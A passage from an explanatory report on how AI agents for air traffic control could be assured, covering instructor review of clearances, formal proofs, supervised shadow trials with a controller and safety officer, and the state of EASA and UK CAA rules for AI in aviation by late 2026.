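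Instructors can also review part of the results. A program could select the 50 clearances with the smallest safety margins and make a three-minute recording of each. An instructor could watch them in two and a half hours and judge whether the agent had been careless or the program had been too strict. The instructor should also see some randomly chosen clearances, in case the program misses a type of error.

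#### Formal methods

Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program has a property in every situation that meets stated assumptions. For instance, a developer might try to prove that an agent never clears an aircraft to climb through another's level unless the two will stay 5 miles apart for long enough. The assumptions might include a climb rate of at least 900 feet a minute and a pilot delay of at most 40 seconds.

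Such a proof would cover every arrangement of traffic, including ones no tester had thought of, but not an aircraft that climbed at 800 feet a minute. It also would not show that the agent's plans were sensible.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the agent. Hawk's rules are written out, so a developer can examine them one by one. The neural network in the explainability case study has two hidden layers of 64 units each. Since 2017, researchers have been able to prove some properties of collision-avoidance networks of roughly that size, but a proof about a whole sector of traffic would be harder.

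Another option is to prove that a separate, simpler program blocks every clearance that does not ensure separation. This would prevent the agent from creating some conflicts, but it would not resolve existing ones. If the program blocked every clearance from the agent, two converging aircraft would stay on their original tracks.

#### Supervised trials

A shadow trial like the one Project Bluebird planned would provide 1,080 sector hours if it ran in one sector for 12 hours a day for 90 days. If no losses of separation occurred in that time, the upper bound on their rate would be 2.8 per 1,000 hours. Examiners would have to reset the simulated aircraft's positions regularly to keep them close to the real traffic, but frequent resets would hide mistakes that take a long time to cause trouble.

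The explainability case study describes a hypothetical next step, in which a reinforcement learning agent that has passed MBT enters a trial in one London sector. The agent recommends clearances to a controller, who can accept, change or reject them and gives every instruction to the pilots. The agent does not learn during the trial. A dedicated safety officer monitors it, the system records every recommendation and response, and CAA observers take part in the oversight.

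In the case study's scenario, the agent has already passed the exam, but the trial's organisers would still have to establish in advance which conditions it can handle, detect traffic unlike anything in its training, and decide who can stop the trial and on what grounds. One proposed warning signal is the agent's estimate of its future reward. According to the case study, a low estimate would show only that the agent expected less reward, which might have little to do with how far apart the aircraft were.

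A trial of this kind assesses the agent and the controller together. Even if no aircraft lose separation, the agent may have made mistakes that the controller caught. Examiners should therefore simulate what would have happened if the controller had accepted each rejected recommendation. They should not treat every rejection as an error by the agent, because controllers in experiments by Westin and colleagues sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions.

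The controller's attention may also decline as the agent improves. The case study notes that people who mainly monitor automation can lose track of the situation, even if the system only gives advice. Procter and Rouncefield also raise the risk that controllers who supervise will lose their skills, and suggest regular periods of hands-on control. A trial of a few weeks could easily end before either problem appeared.

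### What regulators required by late 2026

Neither the UK nor the EU appears to have had detailed rules in force for approving AI agents in air traffic control by late 2026. Existing rules for air traffic services still applied, but those specific to AI were mostly guidance or proposals.

EASA groups AI systems by how much they do without a person. The examples below apply its levels to BAW123.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
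|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information that is not linked to a decision | A program tidies up old radar records of BAW123's flight |
| 1 | Assists a person | The agent suggests FL320 and the controller decides |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | The agent clears BAW123 to FL320 while a controller watches and can overrule it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The agent controls the whole sector alone |

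Keane and colleagues place Project Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3. During an MBT run, nobody approves the agent's clearances, so the exam is closest to Level 3. The first operational use would probably be at a lower level. The Alan Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate", and that the team planned to explore more realistic uses in the meantime.

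An agent that controls well alone may not be a good adviser. If a controller needs ten seconds to consider a suggestion and another ten to transmit it and hear the readback, an aircraft at 480 knots flies 2.7 nautical miles in that time. A suggestion that would have worked immediately might then be too late. But an agent that failed MBT because of occasional unsafe clearances might still be useful to a controller who checked each one. An agent intended as an adviser therefore needs its own exam, with a controller taking part.

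In Europe, EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. It has since released a further issue for comment that adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning. In a separate step towards binding rules, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI are to follow. As described, the proposal would not cover Hawk, Falcon, Mallard or Project Bluebird's reinforcement learning agents, because none of them relies on supervised or unsupervised learning to choose clearances.

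EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each part of aviation. The terms of reference list the regulations on controller licensing, air traffic management and ground equipment among those concerned. An agent could fall under all three because it would do a controller's job but be approved as equipment.

The UK is not bound by these proposals, but Keane and colleagues expect the CAA's guidance to develop similarly. The CAA's publication on AI, CAP 2970, covers transparency, explainability and human oversight. The explainability case study calls CAP 2970 incomplete and says there is no established route for bringing reinforcement learning into live UK airspace, even to support a controller's decisions. Carvell and colleagues plan to discuss with the regulator more formal ways of assuring agents.

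Until such a route exists, a developer could include an MBT pass in an assurance case, which the CAA already recommends for safety. The pass would support only the claim that one version of the agent met the listed criteria in three exercises, in the judgement of the instructors and assessor. A claim that the agent was safe to control a real sector would also need evidence from the later stages.
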